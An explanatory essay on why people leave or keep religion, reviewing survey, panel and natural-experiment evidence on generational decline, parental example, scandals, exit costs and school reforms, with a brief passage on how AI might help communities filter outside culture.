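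Some people move in and out of religion more than once. Cranney and colleagues analysed a survey that followed Americans who were in middle or high school in 1994–95. Most of the movement from religion to "none" came between 1996 and 2001–02, as the students became adults. After that, people joined religions at about the same rate as they left them, so the percentage of nones can stay steady even when many individuals are switching.

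### Generations and individuals

Cohort replacement can make a country less religious without any adult changing religion. Suppose half the adults in a town are old and half are young, and 10% of the old and 40% of the young are nones, so 25% of all adults are nones. Once the old have died and another generation like the young has grown up, 40% of adults are nones, although nobody left a religion as an adult.

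Cranney and colleagues think cohort replacement explains most of the rise in American nones, from about 5% of adults three decades ago to about 30%. Among people born in 1950, the share of nones rose only from the low to the mid-20s between 2007 and 2022. Among people born in 2000, the share was in the high 40s by 2022. The gap between these generations is several times larger than the change within the older one. LSE's *Religion is in decline in the West and America is no exception* (2016) describes the same generational pattern across Western countries.

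Many people do leave religion. In a 2016 Pew report that Cranney and colleagues cite, 78% of nones had grown up in a religion. But most surveys cover only adults, so a girl who stops believing at 15 is already a none when she first becomes eligible. Her change of mind then appears in the data as a difference between generations. Cohort replacement therefore includes many real departures, most of them by people too young to be surveyed.

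### Whether adults change their views for good

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested how often adults make lasting changes in what they think and do. They used 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, on subjects from abortion to churchgoing. Interviewers asked each adult the questions three times over a four-year period between 2006 and 2014.

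Kiley and Vaisey compared two models. In the "active updating" model, a person starts from her last answer and adjusts it in response to whatever has happened since, so any change becomes her new starting point. In the "settled dispositions" model, she has a fixed baseline. Her answers may vary with her mood or the news, but they return to it. Two interviews can't distinguish the models, because both allow a person to give a different answer the second time. With a third interview, the researchers could fit this equation:

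predicted third answer = a + b × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here a is a constant, b measures how predictable the answers are overall, and φ is the weight on the more recent answer. If views are settled, the first and second answers predict the third equally well, and φ is 0.5. If changes last, the second answer predicts the third better than the first does, and φ moves toward 1.

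One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of these changes had been temporary or mistaken, about half, or 129 people, would have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. Even if the true number were double that, more than 98% would have made no lasting change.

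The other questions gave similar results. About 40% of the 183 items showed no sign of lasting change, and for most items the researchers estimated that under 1% of people had changed lastingly. Vaisey and Kiley (2021) repeated the analysis with a different statistical method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of 536 tests and active updating in 16%. The rest were inconclusive.

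Religious behaviour is partly an exception. In the second analysis, half of the tests on religious behaviours such as church attendance showed lasting change, the highest proportion for any subject. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that a person who starts going to church makes friends there who help to keep her attending. The method can detect whether some people changed for good, but not how many.

The method may miss some lasting changes, because four years is a short time and errors in people's answers look the same as temporary changes. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to longer-running surveys in which attitudes did shift after major life transitions. A later paper, *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, covers 609 items from seven surveys in five countries. It reports that change within individuals is common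 but generally small, and that in the United States it is less common among college graduates than among others.

All this suggests that what adults learn in a few ordinary years seldom causes large, lasting changes in their views. Someone who expects more information to transform believers' values can fairly reply that adults encounter very little of the relevant information in those years. But then the transformation would have to come from something most adults never experience, and surveys of their ordinary lives can't show what its result would be.

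### Religious decline across generations

Sociologists who study secularization also place most of the change between generations. David Voas analysed the first round of the European Social Survey in *The Rise and Fall of Fuzzy Fidelity in Europe*. He found that each generation was less religious than the one before in every country surveyed, and that the size of the fall over the last century was remarkably similar across the continent. "Fuzzy fidelity" is his name for the middle ground between being religious and being completely unreligious. According to IARJ, an association of religion journalists, Voas and a colleague, Brauer, now describe a sequence that takes about 200 years. Almost everyone starts out highly religious, then fuzzy believers become the majority, and finally secular people do. On this account, countries differ only in when they started.

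A single round of a survey can't show that religion is declining from one generation to the next. If people became more religious as they aged, the old would be more religious than the young even in a country that wasn't changing. *Modeling Fuzzy Fidelity* simulated several possible explanations and compared the results with nine rounds of the same survey. The best explanation was that each generation passed on less religion than it had received.

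Jörg Stolz and colleagues have extended the theory beyond Europe. As Pew Research Center (2025) summarizes their work, younger generations first attend services less often than their elders, then regard religion as less important in their lives, and only later stop identifying with it. Attendance, the most demanding of the three, declines first. *The three stages of religious decline around the world* attributes the process mainly to a breakdown in how parents pass on religion, not to adults abandoning it. As medicine and the welfare state meet needs that religion once met, parents may still teach their children to believe but stop making sacrifices that show they mean it. Children are more likely to believe people who make such sacrifices.

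If this is right, a family can lose its religion without anyone in it examining the case for God and rejecting it. For example, a grandmother might go to Mass every week, her son might go only at Christmas, and her granddaughter might have no religion. That would not make the granddaughter's view less well founded than her grandmother's, since the grandmother may also have inherited hers without examining the case for God.

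The American religious decline has recently slowed or stopped. Cranney and colleagues report that the share of nones has held steady for several years. Mbah's *Is religion making a comeback among young Americans?* describes Pew research, published in late 2026, that found some encouraging signs of religious engagement among younger adults but no conclusive evidence of a wider resurgence. Cohort replacement alone would raise the share of nones, because the generations now dying are much more religious than the youngest adults. For the share to stay level, something has to offset those deaths, such as adults joining religions or religious immigrants arriving. If that offset ends, the share will start rising again.

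The Bible Society, a Christian charity, announced a "Quiet Revival" in Britain in 2025 after its surveys appeared to show a large rise in churchgoing among young adults. The Christian Post's *Surveys showing Christian resurgence among young adults in UK may be 'misleading'* (2026) reports a later Pew analysis that cast doubt on surveys of this kind. The Bible Society's respondents were volunteers from an online panel, who can differ from other people their age. The surveys are therefore weak evidence that this generation has reversed the trend, though some young Britons may well have started going to church.

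### What would happen if the present rates continued

In Pew's figures, American adults raised without a religion are about as likely to have joined one as those raised in a religion are to have ended up with none. About 86 of every 100 adults grew up in a religion, and 20 of those 86, or 23%, now have none. About 12 grew up without a religion and said what religion, if any, they have now, and 3 of those 12, or 25%, have joined one. More people have moved from a religion to none than the other way because far more people started with a religion.

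Suppose that both rates stay the same in every generation, and that parents bring up their children in whatever religion, or lack of one, they have themselves. If n is the share of nones among the parents, the share among their children, once those children are adults, is

0.75n + 0.23(1 − n).

The first term is the children of nones who remain nones, and the second is the children of religious parents who leave. If we start from 13%, the share of today's adults who grew up without a religion, we get 30% in the first generation, then 39%, 43% and 46%. The rise slows because each generation has fewer religious children who could leave and more non-religious children who could join a religion. It stops when the two flows are equal, at 0.25n = 0.23(1 − n), so n is about 48%.

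So even if people with a religion keep leaving it at today's rate, some of the population may always have one. The larger number of leavers is therefore poor evidence by itself that people converge on unbelief.

The 48% is sensitive to small changes in the inputs and is not a forecast. Pew rounds to whole percentages, so the 3 in the calculation could be anything from 2.5 to 3.5, which alone would put the result between about 53% and 44%. Differences between age groups matter more. Among adults under 30 who grew up in a religion, 35% now have none, and 20% of those who grew up without one have joined one. If those rates held, nones would settle at about 64%. Among people aged 65 and over, the rates are 13% and 46%, which would give 22%. Neither result is a reliable guide, because the young have had less time to join or return, and the old made most of their choices when the country was more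 religious.

The calculation also leaves out births and migration. Religious people tend to have more children, which would lower the share of nones. Cranney and colleagues note that most countries are becoming less religious while the world as a whole is becoming more so, because births are concentrated in religious regions such as sub-Saharan Africa. The calculation is also based on what people call themselves, which is an uncertain guide to what they believe, since about three in ten American nones believe in hell.

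## Family, friends and the cost of leaving

Most people who grow up in a religion keep it, and their upbringing helps explain who does. Alper and colleagues asked Americans raised in a religion whether their childhood experience of it was mostly positive or mostly negative. Of those who said mostly positive, 84% still had the same religion and 10% had become nones. Of those who said mostly negative, 24% had kept the religion and 69% had become nones.

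This may mean that unhappy religious childhoods lead people to leave their religion. But Alper and colleagues warn that people who leave may also come to remember their childhoods more negatively.

Questions about what a family did are less open to this problem. Alper and colleagues also scored people's childhood homes by how often they went to services, how often their parents talked about religion, how many religious practices they kept up, such as saying grace, and how religious they considered the household. Of people from the highest-scoring homes, 82% had kept their religion. The figure fell to 77%, 62% and 47% as homes became less religious. Memory can distort these answers too, but most people can probably recall whether they went to church every week more reliably than whether they enjoyed it.

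### Parents who act on what they say

Psychologists have tried to find out which part of a religious upbringing matters most. In 2009 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that people protect themselves from deception by watching whether others act on what they say. He argued that sacrifices such as fasting, giving away money or remaining celibate are persuasive because someone would be unlikely to make them without believing what he says. He called these acts credibility-enhancing displays. A father who tells his daughter that God hears prayers has only made a claim. If he also gets up at five every morning to pray, she can see that he believes it, though he could still be wrong.

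Jonathan Lanman and Michael Buhrmester built a questionnaire to measure how many of these displays people had seen as children. Dolan (2017), in *This fascinating concept could help us better understand why belief in God*, describes their two studies, which covered 316 Americans. They asked, for example, how far people's caregivers had acted fairly toward others because their religion taught them to. People who had seen more displays were more certain that God exists, and people who had seen fewer were more certain that God doesn't. The researchers also measured general religious teaching, but when they put both measures into the same statistical model, only the displays predicted how certain people were.

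Lanman cautions that people were describing their parents from memory. The wording of the questions is also a problem, because two brothers may remember the same honest mother, but the one who still believes may credit her honesty to her religion while the other credits it to her character.

In *The Origins of Religious Disbelief* (2021), Gervais, Najle and Caluori used a nationally representative sample of 1,417 American adults to compare displays with three other possible explanations of disbelief. These were that people who feel safe and trust public institutions need religion less, that some people find it harder to imagine other minds, including God's, and that disbelievers think more reflectively.

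Seeing few displays in childhood was the strongest of the four predictors of disbelief, with a standardized coefficient of 0.28. This means that a group that had seen fewer displays by one standard deviation would score 0.28 standard deviations higher on disbelief than a group that was alike on everything else in the model. The coefficient was 0.13 for a reflective thinking style, 0.05 for difficulty in taking other people's perspectives, and about zero for feeling secure. The researchers also estimated that someone who had seen the fewest possible displays but was otherwise average had a 31% chance of not believing in God, compared with 20% for someone who had the highest possible score for reflection but was otherwise average.

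Gervais and colleagues acknowledge that their test may have been biased towards displays of faith as an explanation, because people reported both their upbringing and their present beliefs, and one report may have influenced the other. Devout parents may also pass on genes for a temperament that inclines their children to religion, in which case the children might have believed even if they had never seen their parents fast or pray.

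Researchers on a much larger project reached a similar conclusion after surveying nearly 25,000 people in Brazil, China, Denmark, Japan, Britain and the United States, according to Brunel University of London's *Study explains global rise in atheism and shows that atheists now outnumber*. They found that the strongest influences on belief in God were parental upbringing and what a society expects people to believe. Parents hostile to religion had little effect on whether their children believed in God, but a strong effect on whether the children morally opposed religion.

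These findings are hard to reconcile with how many atheists explain their atheism. Gervais told PsyPost that the atheists he meets often seem convinced that they are atheists because they are rational and scientifically minded, but that this isn't a major predictor of atheism in large surveys. He wonders whether the atheists' accounts or the surveys are wrong.

People's stated reasons for leaving a religion and explanations based on their upbringing could both be right. Suppose two friends read the same critical history of their church. One, whose parents gave a tenth of their income to the church, finds its replies good enough. The other, whose parents went only at Christmas, stops believing. The book was her reason, but a survey comparing the two women would find that they differed in their parents' religious commitment. Gervais and colleagues found a similar pattern: reflective thinking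 predicted disbelief moderately well among people who had seen the fewest displays of religious commitment, and not at all among those who had seen the most. In *Predicting age of atheism*, Langston, Speed and Coleman found that among atheists who had once believed, those who had seen more of these displays stopped believing at a later age.

### Scandal and hypocrisy

Turpin, Andersen and Lanman (2018), in *CREDs, CRUDs, and Catholic Scandals*, tested whether visible sacrifice strengthens belief and visible hypocrisy weakens it. They told 185 Irish Catholics over the age of 30 that the study was about memory for news stories. They randomly assigned each person to read about a priest who died helping others, about an unrepentant abuser whom the Church had protected, or about cookery. Participants then sorted religious words as "real" or "imaginary" as fast as they could, which is meant to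 reveal associations that people might not admit to. Finally, they answered questions about their beliefs, their Catholic identity and the example their parents had set.

Neither story about a priest had a statistically significant effect on any measure. The average score on the religious belief scale was 42.1 after the story about the priest who died, 38.6 after the one about abuse and 37.8 after the one about cookery. Parents' displays predicted all three questionnaire measures, but not the speed test. The study was large enough to reliably detect an effect that accounted for about 5% of the variation in people's answers, but it could have missed a smaller one.

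The participants still called themselves Catholic after more than two decades of news about abuse and cover-ups, so anyone such news could drive away had probably already left. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how someone would react to reading a story like this for the first time.

Bottan and Perez-Truglia (2015), in *Losing my religion*, collected the dates and places of 3,024 Catholic abuse scandals in the United States between 1980 and 2010. Many people first learned of local abuse from these scandals. Most became public decades after the alleged abuse, so the timing of the news probably had little to do with how religious the area was becoming. That makes the scandals a natural experiment, in which an outside event affects some people and not others for reasons unrelated to their beliefs.

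A Catholic abuse scandal reduced religious participation in its zip code by about 3%, which would be about 9% of the local Catholics, and the loss lasted more than ten years. Belief in God and in an afterlife did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The estimates rule out a fall as large as the one in participation, but not a small one. Some Catholics joined other churches in the first three years but later had no affiliation. *Substitution and Stigma* (Hungerman, 2011) estimates that the Catholic Church lost two million members nationally because of the abuse scandal, and that both non-Catholic churches and the unaffiliated gained.

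In *Credibility Enhancing Displays, religious scandal and the decline of Irish Catholic orthodoxy*, Turpin and Willard surveyed 247 adults in Ireland whose parents had baptised them as Catholics. They looked separately at people who had given up Catholicism altogether and at "liminal" Catholics, who kept the identity but rejected the Church's teachings.

| | Catholics | Liminal Catholics | Ex-Catholics |
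|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 97 | 60 | 90 |
| Believe in God | 99% | 100% | 23% |
| Parents' displays, average score out of 7 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Average guess at the share of priests who had abused children | 20% | 36% | 39.5% |

Liminal Catholics and ex-Catholics had almost equally low opinions of the clergy, but only the ex-Catholics had mostly stopped believing in God, and they had seen far fewer displays of faith at home. Both groups may have formed their opinion of priests after rejecting the Church, so the survey can't show that scandal pushed them out. But together with the American results, it suggests that scandal can separate people from a church without changing their minds about God. Falling church membership therefore doesn't measure what believers would think after learning more.

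### Friends, marriage and politics

Adults' beliefs also depend partly on the people around them. *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965), by the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark, describes how a small religious group, later known as the Unification Church, won its first American converts. Friendship with members mattered a great deal. Some people who accepted much of the doctrine but had close ties outside the group never joined.

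Friends are also a large part of what churchgoers would lose by leaving. Chaeyoon Lim and Robert Putnam found in *Religion, Social Networks, and Life Satisfaction* (2010) that 33% of Americans who attended weekly and had three to five close friends in their congregation were extremely satisfied with their lives, compared with 19% of weekly attenders with no close friends there. Happy people may make friends more easily, but most regular churchgoers would expect to miss those friendships if they lost them.

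Marriage can lead people to leave a religion or to stay in it. Some former Catholics in Pew's survey became Protestants partly because they had married someone of a different religion, while a devout spouse can keep an unbeliever in church for decades.

Researchers have studied politics more, partly because it might explain why the number of American nones began to rise when it did. Michael Hout and Claude Fischer reported in 2002 that the share of adults with no religious preference had doubled during the 1990s, from 7% to 14%, and that the increase was among liberals and moderates. Most of the new nones still held some religious beliefs. Hout and Fischer argued that people with weak ties to religion had stopped claiming one because they associated it with conservative politics, a process now often called political backlash.

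This pattern could also arise if people lost their religion first and became liberal afterwards. Gervais and colleagues' survey has the same ambiguity, because they questioned each person only once. Social liberalism predicted disbelief more strongly than anything else they measured, with a coefficient of 0.44. To find out which came first, researchers need to interview the same people repeatedly. Hout and Fischer did this in 2014 with interviews from the General Social Survey, and concluded that politics more likely changed religion than the reverse.

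Michele Margolis found something similar over a longer period in *From Politics to the Pews* (2018), using a study that followed Americans who finished high school in 1965. Many drifted away from church as young adults, when they were also settling on a political party. When they later had children, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to go back. So whether parents returned to church depended partly on which party they had joined years earlier.

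Leaving a religion can also change a person's politics. In *Religion, Identity, and Preferences*, Klein Teeselink and Melios used the clergy scandals to study how ceasing to identify as Catholic affects people's political views. Using data on millions of college freshmen and on county voting, they found that leaving the Church made people more progressive about social issues and gender roles and moved them to the left overall, although their views on health care and military spending became more conservative. Their conclusion assumes that the scandals affected politics only by causing people to leave, but the scandals might also have made Catholics who stayed less willing to accept the bishops' political advice.

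If backlash explains much of the rise in nones, many of them left because of what religion had come to stand for in politics. Some may have thought carefully about that, and it does matter when deciding which groups to belong to. But someone who left for this reason might have kept her religion in a country where it had different political allies, even if she knew the same facts about God.

### When leaving costs a family

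A person can stop believing without anyone knowing, but others will notice if she leaves a close community. The cost of exit is what she would lose by leaving, such as her marriage, her job or contact with her parents. When this cost is high, people's behaviour is a poor guide to what they believe.

The anthropologist Ayala Fader spent years with ultra-Orthodox Jews in New York who led what they called double lives. In *Hidden Heretics* (2020), she describes men and women who had stopped believing that God gave the Torah to Moses but still dressed, ate and prayed as their neighbours did. Many had children whose school places and marriage prospects depended on the family's reputation, and some had spouses who still believed. For *Becoming Un-Orthodox* (2014), Lynn Davidman interviewed forty people who had left Hasidic communities. Many had secretly broken rules before leaving, for example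 by trying forbidden food, while still appearing observant at home.

Simon Cottee found similar concealment among the former Muslims he interviewed in Britain and Canada for *The Apostates* (2015). Some continued to fast or wear a headscarf in front of their parents. They often feared hurting, shaming or losing their families. In countries where apostasy is a crime, the risks are much greater, and few apostates are likely to tell a survey interviewer that they have left the religion.

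The Amish, a Christian group in North America that avoids much modern technology, let young people choose whether to be baptized, usually around the age of 20. Someone who leaves before baptism can normally keep visiting her family. If she leaves afterwards, the church may shun her, and relatives may refuse to eat at the same table. About 85% of Amish children eventually join the church, according to *The Amish* (2013) by Donald Kraybill, Karen Johnson-Weiner and Steven Nolt.

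It is hard to tell how much of that 85% is due to conviction. Charles Hurst and David McConnell reported in *An Amish Paradox* (2010) that the strictest Amish groups in one Ohio settlement kept more of their children than the more relaxed ones. Henrich's theory would predict this, because children in strict groups see their parents give up more. But those children also have fewer friends and skills that would help them live elsewhere, so the difficulty of leaving would produce the same result.

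Some researchers have tried to count hidden unbelievers without asking anyone to admit to being one. They give two random groups a list of harmless statements and ask each person only how many are true of her. One group's list also includes a statement that she doesn't believe in God. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share who don't believe. Gervais and colleagues cite an estimate from this kind of method that about 26% of Americans are atheists, compared with about 3% in direct surveys.

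Fear of exposure probably explains only part of that gap, because many people who reject the label "atheist" will say they don't believe in God if the question doesn't use that word. In Gervais and colleagues' own survey, 19% of people said directly that they didn't believe in God, but only 5% chose "atheist" to describe themselves.

Clergy are among the people with the most to lose by leaving. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the social worker Linda LaScola interviewed five Protestant ministers for *Preachers Who Are Not Believers* (2010). All five were still leading congregations and hiding their views from most of the people around them. They were not all unbelievers in the same sense, since some of the liberal ministers still used the word "God" for something that wasn't a supernatural being. The ministers worried about their income, their families and the distress they would cause,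 and a minister who resigns in middle age may have no other profession. A later book, *Caught in the Pulpit* (2013), added about thirty interviews. Since the participants were volunteers, neither work can show how common such ministers are.

The congregation of one of these ministers sees someone who has given his working life to the faith. Such a sacrifice ought to prove sincerity, and it may have done so when he was ordained. He now stays in the ministry because he would lose more by leaving.

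People who conceal their disbelief complicate the question of what a believer would want if she knew more. Such a person may already have learned much of what a theorist imagines telling her, and changed her mind. An observer who judged by her behaviour would wrongly conclude that the information had made no difference. She may want to leave and stay only out of fear, or she may have decided after careful thought that she cares more about her children's place in the community than about saying what she thinks.

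### Keeping the outside world out

Strict communities also try to prevent doubts from arising. In 2012 tens of thousands of ultra-Orthodox men filled a New York baseball stadium for a rally about the dangers of the internet. Prevention takes a lot of work and often fails. Many of the people in Fader's book found one another through blogs and messaging groups.

In 2025 Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued that AI could make it much easier to insulate people from outside culture. To set other dangers aside, he assumes that neither AI systems nor a few people using them seize power, that ordinary people share in the wealth AI creates, and that no government decides what AI must teach. He thinks outside culture would then become more frightening, because AI could fit entertainment and sales pitches to each person's weaknesses, and that parents would often have good reason to protect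 their children from it.

They would also have much better tools. Today a religious family has to check books and films one by one and often accept worse substitutes. With AI, it could have thousands of good novels that fit its faith, a tutor who teaches advanced mathematics without mentioning evolution, and a monitor that reads every message the children receive. If nobody needed a job, children in closed communities would no longer lose careers by growing up there. If medicine ended ageing, the elders who made the rules might never give way to a younger generation.

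Shlegeris offers this as a possibility he isn't confident in. He mainly disagrees with friends who expect believers to change their minds after enough careful thought. He thinks most people would put a belief that is central to their identity ahead of a principle such as "believe what you would believe if you were smarter and better informed". If an AI told a devout Christian that his faith was unfounded, Shlegeris expects the Christian would look for another AI.

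Some readers objected that AI companies already publish rules that would stop their models from keeping people ignorant. Others answered that the current rules leave parents much freedom. Shlegeris added that customers will pay for models that share their outlook, and that it would be illiberal to make everyone reflect in one approved way.

Another objection was that nobody could sell an AI that kept a person from ever talking to an honest one. Most people would eventually meet an honest AI that cared about them, out of curiosity or by accident, and it could persuade them to keep talking. Shlegeris replied that people will have good reason to let their own AI supervise conversations with unfamiliar ones, since some of those will try to rob them. The same supervision could keep out the honest AI. The disagreement is partly about whether people could be protected from manipulation without also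 being shielded from unwelcome truths.

Controlling information seems to be only part of what keeps a community together. Amish teenagers know about cars and television, and most of them still join. If Henrich and Lanman are right, the teenagers join partly because they have watched their parents give things up. AI that made separation easy and comfortable would remove some of those sacrifices. Lanman, like Stolz and colleagues, expects secure parents to make fewer sacrifices and their children to believe less. A rich community that filtered out every argument against its faith might therefore still lose that faith over several generations.

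## Does education weaken religious belief? Evidence from school reforms

In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents in Wisconsin to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The parents feared that high school would draw the children away from the church. David Hume and John Stuart Mill also expected education and science to weaken religion, although they didn't see this as a danger.

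Compulsory schooling is a useful test of that prediction because children have to attend whether or not they are curious, and they learn some things their parents would not have chosen to teach them.

### Why comparing graduates with non-graduates can't settle it

A single survey can support either answer. Hungerman (2013) points out in *The Effect of Education on Religion* that Americans with more than 12 years of schooling go to religious services more often than those with less, which suggests that education makes people more religious. But between 1972 and 2008 Americans became better educated and went to services less often, which suggests the opposite.

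Neither comparison isolates the effect of schooling. A girl who enjoys belonging to groups may stay longer in school and also stay in her church. A sceptical boy may go to university and stop believing, but he might have stopped even if he had left school at 15. Comparing decades has a similar problem, because television, contraception and much else spread at the same time as longer schooling.

Raising the school-leaving age comes close to randomly assigning some teenagers to an extra year of school, an experiment no researcher could run. Children slightly too old for the new law can leave, while children a few months younger have to stay. The two groups grew up with similar parents, clergy and television programmes. If the younger group turns out less religious than the general trend would predict, the extra schooling is a likely explanation.

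### Longer schooling in Canada and Europe

Quebec raised its leaving age from 14 to 15 in 1961. Most pupils were staying on anyway, so those who turned 14 that year ended up with only about 0.2 more years of schooling, on average, than the trend would have given them. The share who reported no religion as adults was about 1 percentage point higher. If the law affected religion only by keeping some people in school, the effect of a full year is

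1 percentage point ÷ 0.2 years = 5 percentage points per year.

Quebec was unusual in 1961 because it was at the start of the Quiet Revolution, when the provincial government took over schools and hospitals that the Catholic Church had run. Hungerman therefore used law changes in seven provinces between 1938 and 1969, along with three provinces that made no change. The data covered 755,386 people from four censuses.

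An extra year of schooling raised the share of people with no religion by 4.4 to 5.7 percentage points, which is large compared with the average share of 8.5%. Leaving out Quebec hardly changed the result, but leaving out Alberta lowered it to 2.5 points. In a simple comparison using the same data, however, people with more schooling were more likely to have a religion. Hungerman attributes this to traits, such as a taste for civic life, that lead people both to stay in school and to go to church, and so hid the effect of schooling itself.

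Canadians gained about two years of schooling between 1971 and 2001. At 4.4 points per year of schooling, that would account for most of the 11.7-point rise in the share with no religion. But this calculation assumes that everyone responds to schooling as these pupils did, and the laws added schooling only for teenagers who would otherwise have dropped out. People who were always going to university may respond differently, and they are closer to the reflective person philosophers imagine.

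The census also asked only what religion people had, so some of those who stopped calling themselves Anglican may still have believed in God. Mocan and Pogorelova (2017), in *Compulsory schooling laws and formation of beliefs*, looked beyond affiliation in their study of reforms in 14 European countries, mostly from the 1960s and 1970s. People whom the reforms kept in school longer described themselves as less religious, went to fewer services and prayed less often. The fall in prayer is informative because people often pray alone, when they aren't doing it to impress others.

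In *Education Promoted Secularization*, Sascha Becker, Markus Nagler and Ludger Woessmann studied German cities between 1890 and 1930, when Protestants' participation in Holy Communion fell by nearly a third. Cities with more pupils in advanced schools had higher church attendance. But when enrolment grew within a city, attendance there later fell, and the researchers found no such link with rising income or urbanization. This evidence is weaker than that from changes in the school leaving age, because a city that was expanding its schools may have been changing in other ways too. The figures also cover whole cities, so they can't show whether the pupils themselves stopped going to church.

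### Making religious instruction optional in Germany

A later German reform changed what schools taught about religion but not the length of schooling. West Germany's 1949 constitution made religious instruction a regular school subject. High-school graduates received about 1,000 hours of it, compared with 240 hours of physics. The churches approved the teachers, and the lessons followed Catholic or Protestant doctrine. Between 1972 and 2004, eight of the eleven West German states began to let pupils take a non-religious ethics class instead of religious instruction.

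*Can Schools Change Religious Attitudes?* (Arold, Woessmann and Zierow, 2024) combined three surveys covering up to 58,000 adults. It compared people who started school before and after their state's reform with people of the same ages in other states. The reform lowered adult religiosity by 7% of a standard deviation, reducing the share of people who called themselves rather or very religious by 2.9 percentage points, from roughly half. Churchgoing and church membership fell by similar amounts, and prayer by slightly less.

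With only eleven states, some of this could be chance. The researchers shuffled the reform dates among the states 1,000 times, and slightly under a tenth of the shuffles produced a fall at least as large as the one found with the real dates. But when they compared only neighbouring counties on either side of a state border, the estimated effect on religiosity was more than twice as large.

Few pupils had switched to ethics. In North Rhine-Westphalia, the share taking it rose only from 6% to 21% over 17 years. So the reform probably also affected pupils who stayed in religious instruction, where the lessons had changed. Bavaria's 1967 Catholic curriculum did not mention non-Christian religions, while the 1979 version had a section on them. An official alternative to religious instruction may also have made being non-religious seem more normal.

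Arold and colleagues found no significant change in trust, reciprocity, volunteering, life satisfaction or political views. This is weak evidence that people can become less religious without changing their other values. If only about 3 people in 100 stopped being religious, even a large change in their values would barely move the overall average. The pupils who left religious instruction took ethics instead, so the study can't show what would happen if schools dropped moral teaching altogether.

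The same adults worked more, had slightly fewer children and earned about 5% more. Lower religiosity can hardly explain all of the extra earnings. If the whole gain came from the 3 in 100 who stopped calling themselves religious, they would have had to earn nearly three times as much as before. Many others may have become a little less religious while still calling themselves religious, but the researchers advise caution about the size of the earnings effect.

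### Teaching evolution in American schools

American reforms of biology teaching come closer to changing a single piece of information that pupils receive. In 1925 a Tennessee court convicted the teacher John Scopes of teaching evolution. In 1968 the Supreme Court overturned a state ban on teaching evolution, and in 1987 it rejected laws that required equal time for creationism. But states' science standards, which set out what pupils should learn, still differed in how fully they covered evolution. Between 2000 and 2009, 22 states expanded that coverage and 15 reduced it.

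Arold (2022), in *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom*, measured these changes using scores other researchers had given each state's standards. A score of 0 means the standards left evolution out or treated it in a creationist way, and 1 means they covered it very fully. The average pupil's state scored 0.65.

States don't choose their standards at random. If a state became more religious, for example, its school board might cut evolution, and a simple comparison would then blame the curriculum for the religiosity. Arold argues that the exact year of a reform is nevertheless close to arbitrary, because it depends on when governors face election and when board members' terms end. Some terms last nine years. The study therefore compares pupils who entered high school before and after a reform in the same state, using this model:

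outcome = β × evolution score + state + birth year + survey year + personal characteristics

The state term removes lasting differences between states, and the birth-year term removes nationwide differences between generations. β is then the estimated effect of moving from a score of 0 to a score of 1.

Pupils learned more about evolution. In a national science test, about 15,500 public-school pupils in their final year answered an average of 32% of the evolution questions correctly. Moving from 0 to 1 on the scale raised that share by 5.8 percentage points, but didn't significantly change pupils' knowledge of other scientific topics.

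Students can learn the right answer for an exam without believing it. To measure belief, Arold used 1,801 adults in the General Social Survey who had said whether human beings developed from earlier species of animals. Overall, 58% said they did. Moving from 0 to 1 on the index of evolution coverage raised this share by 33 percentage points. These adults had left school, so they had no marks to gain by agreeing with their teachers. Full coverage also made people slightly more likely to work in the life sciences, mainly in biology.

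Few states came close to moving the full distance from 0 to 1. Arold estimates that raising every state from the average score to 1 would increase belief in evolution by about 12 points.

Arold then examined 13 measures of religion among the same adults, and none changed by a statistically significant amount. The table shows some of these measures, with approximate 95% ranges calculated from the study's standard errors.

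| Outcome | Share of all adults in the sample (%) | Effect of full coverage (points) | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes in evolution | 58 | +33 | +12 to +54 |
| Believes in God | 87 | −2 | −21 to +17 |
| Has a religious affiliation | 70 | +10 | −11 to +31 |
| Goes to church | 35 | +10 | −13 to +34 |
| Prays | 65 | −11 | −33 to +11 |
| Calls self a religious person | 43 | −21 | −52 to +11 |
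| Average of all 13 religious measures | 50 | −3 | −16 to +10 |

If everyone whom the lessons convinced about evolution had also stopped believing in God, belief in God would have fallen by about 33 points, well outside the range in the table. If one in three of them had stopped believing, the fall would have been 11 points, and the study could easily have missed that. It could also have missed effects as small as those in Canada or Germany. Arold concludes that teaching evolution doesn't crowd out religion, and the version published in 2024 repeats this conclusion. The results make it likely that most people who came to accept evolution kept their faith, but they don't conflict with the studies that found a modest decline.

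The evidence is also stronger on the effects of reducing coverage of evolution than on the effects of expanding it. When Arold analysed the two groups of states separately, reducing coverage clearly lowered belief in evolution. Expanding it had a small effect that was statistically significant only when the analysis left out pupils with the highest and lowest scores. So the finding on religion is partly that people who were taught less about evolution did not become noticeably more religious.

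The effect of the lessons seems to have depended on people's upbringing. Belief in evolution rose most among people raised in mainline Protestant churches, which tend to hold moderate views on the subject. The effect was smaller among people with an evangelical upbringing and those with no religious upbringing, although only the difference between the mainline Protestant and non-religious groups was statistically clear. Many mainline Protestants can accept evolution as the way God created human beings. Evangelicals who read Genesis literally would have to give up more of their beliefs, and they may have rejected the lessons for that reason. If so, the lessons mostly persuaded people who could accept evolution with the least change to their faith.

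### Going to college

No law forces people to go to college, so researchers have instead followed the same people before and after college age. In 2007 Jeremy Uecker, Mark Regnerus and Margaret Vaaler used a survey that began with American teenagers in 1994–95. By early adulthood, about three-quarters of those who had never gone to college attended services less often than before, compared with under two-thirds of students at four-year colleges. Those who hadn't gone to college were also more likely to have stopped identifying with a religion.

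In a 2011 study using a different survey, Damon Mayrl and Uecker looked at the content of young people's beliefs. In general, college students were no more likely than others to develop more liberal religious beliefs, and in some respects they were more likely to keep the beliefs they started with. Changes in belief were more closely related to the people students and their peers knew than to whether they attended college. Mayrl and Uecker suggest that a campus has room for many social groups, including religious ones where believers can feel at home.

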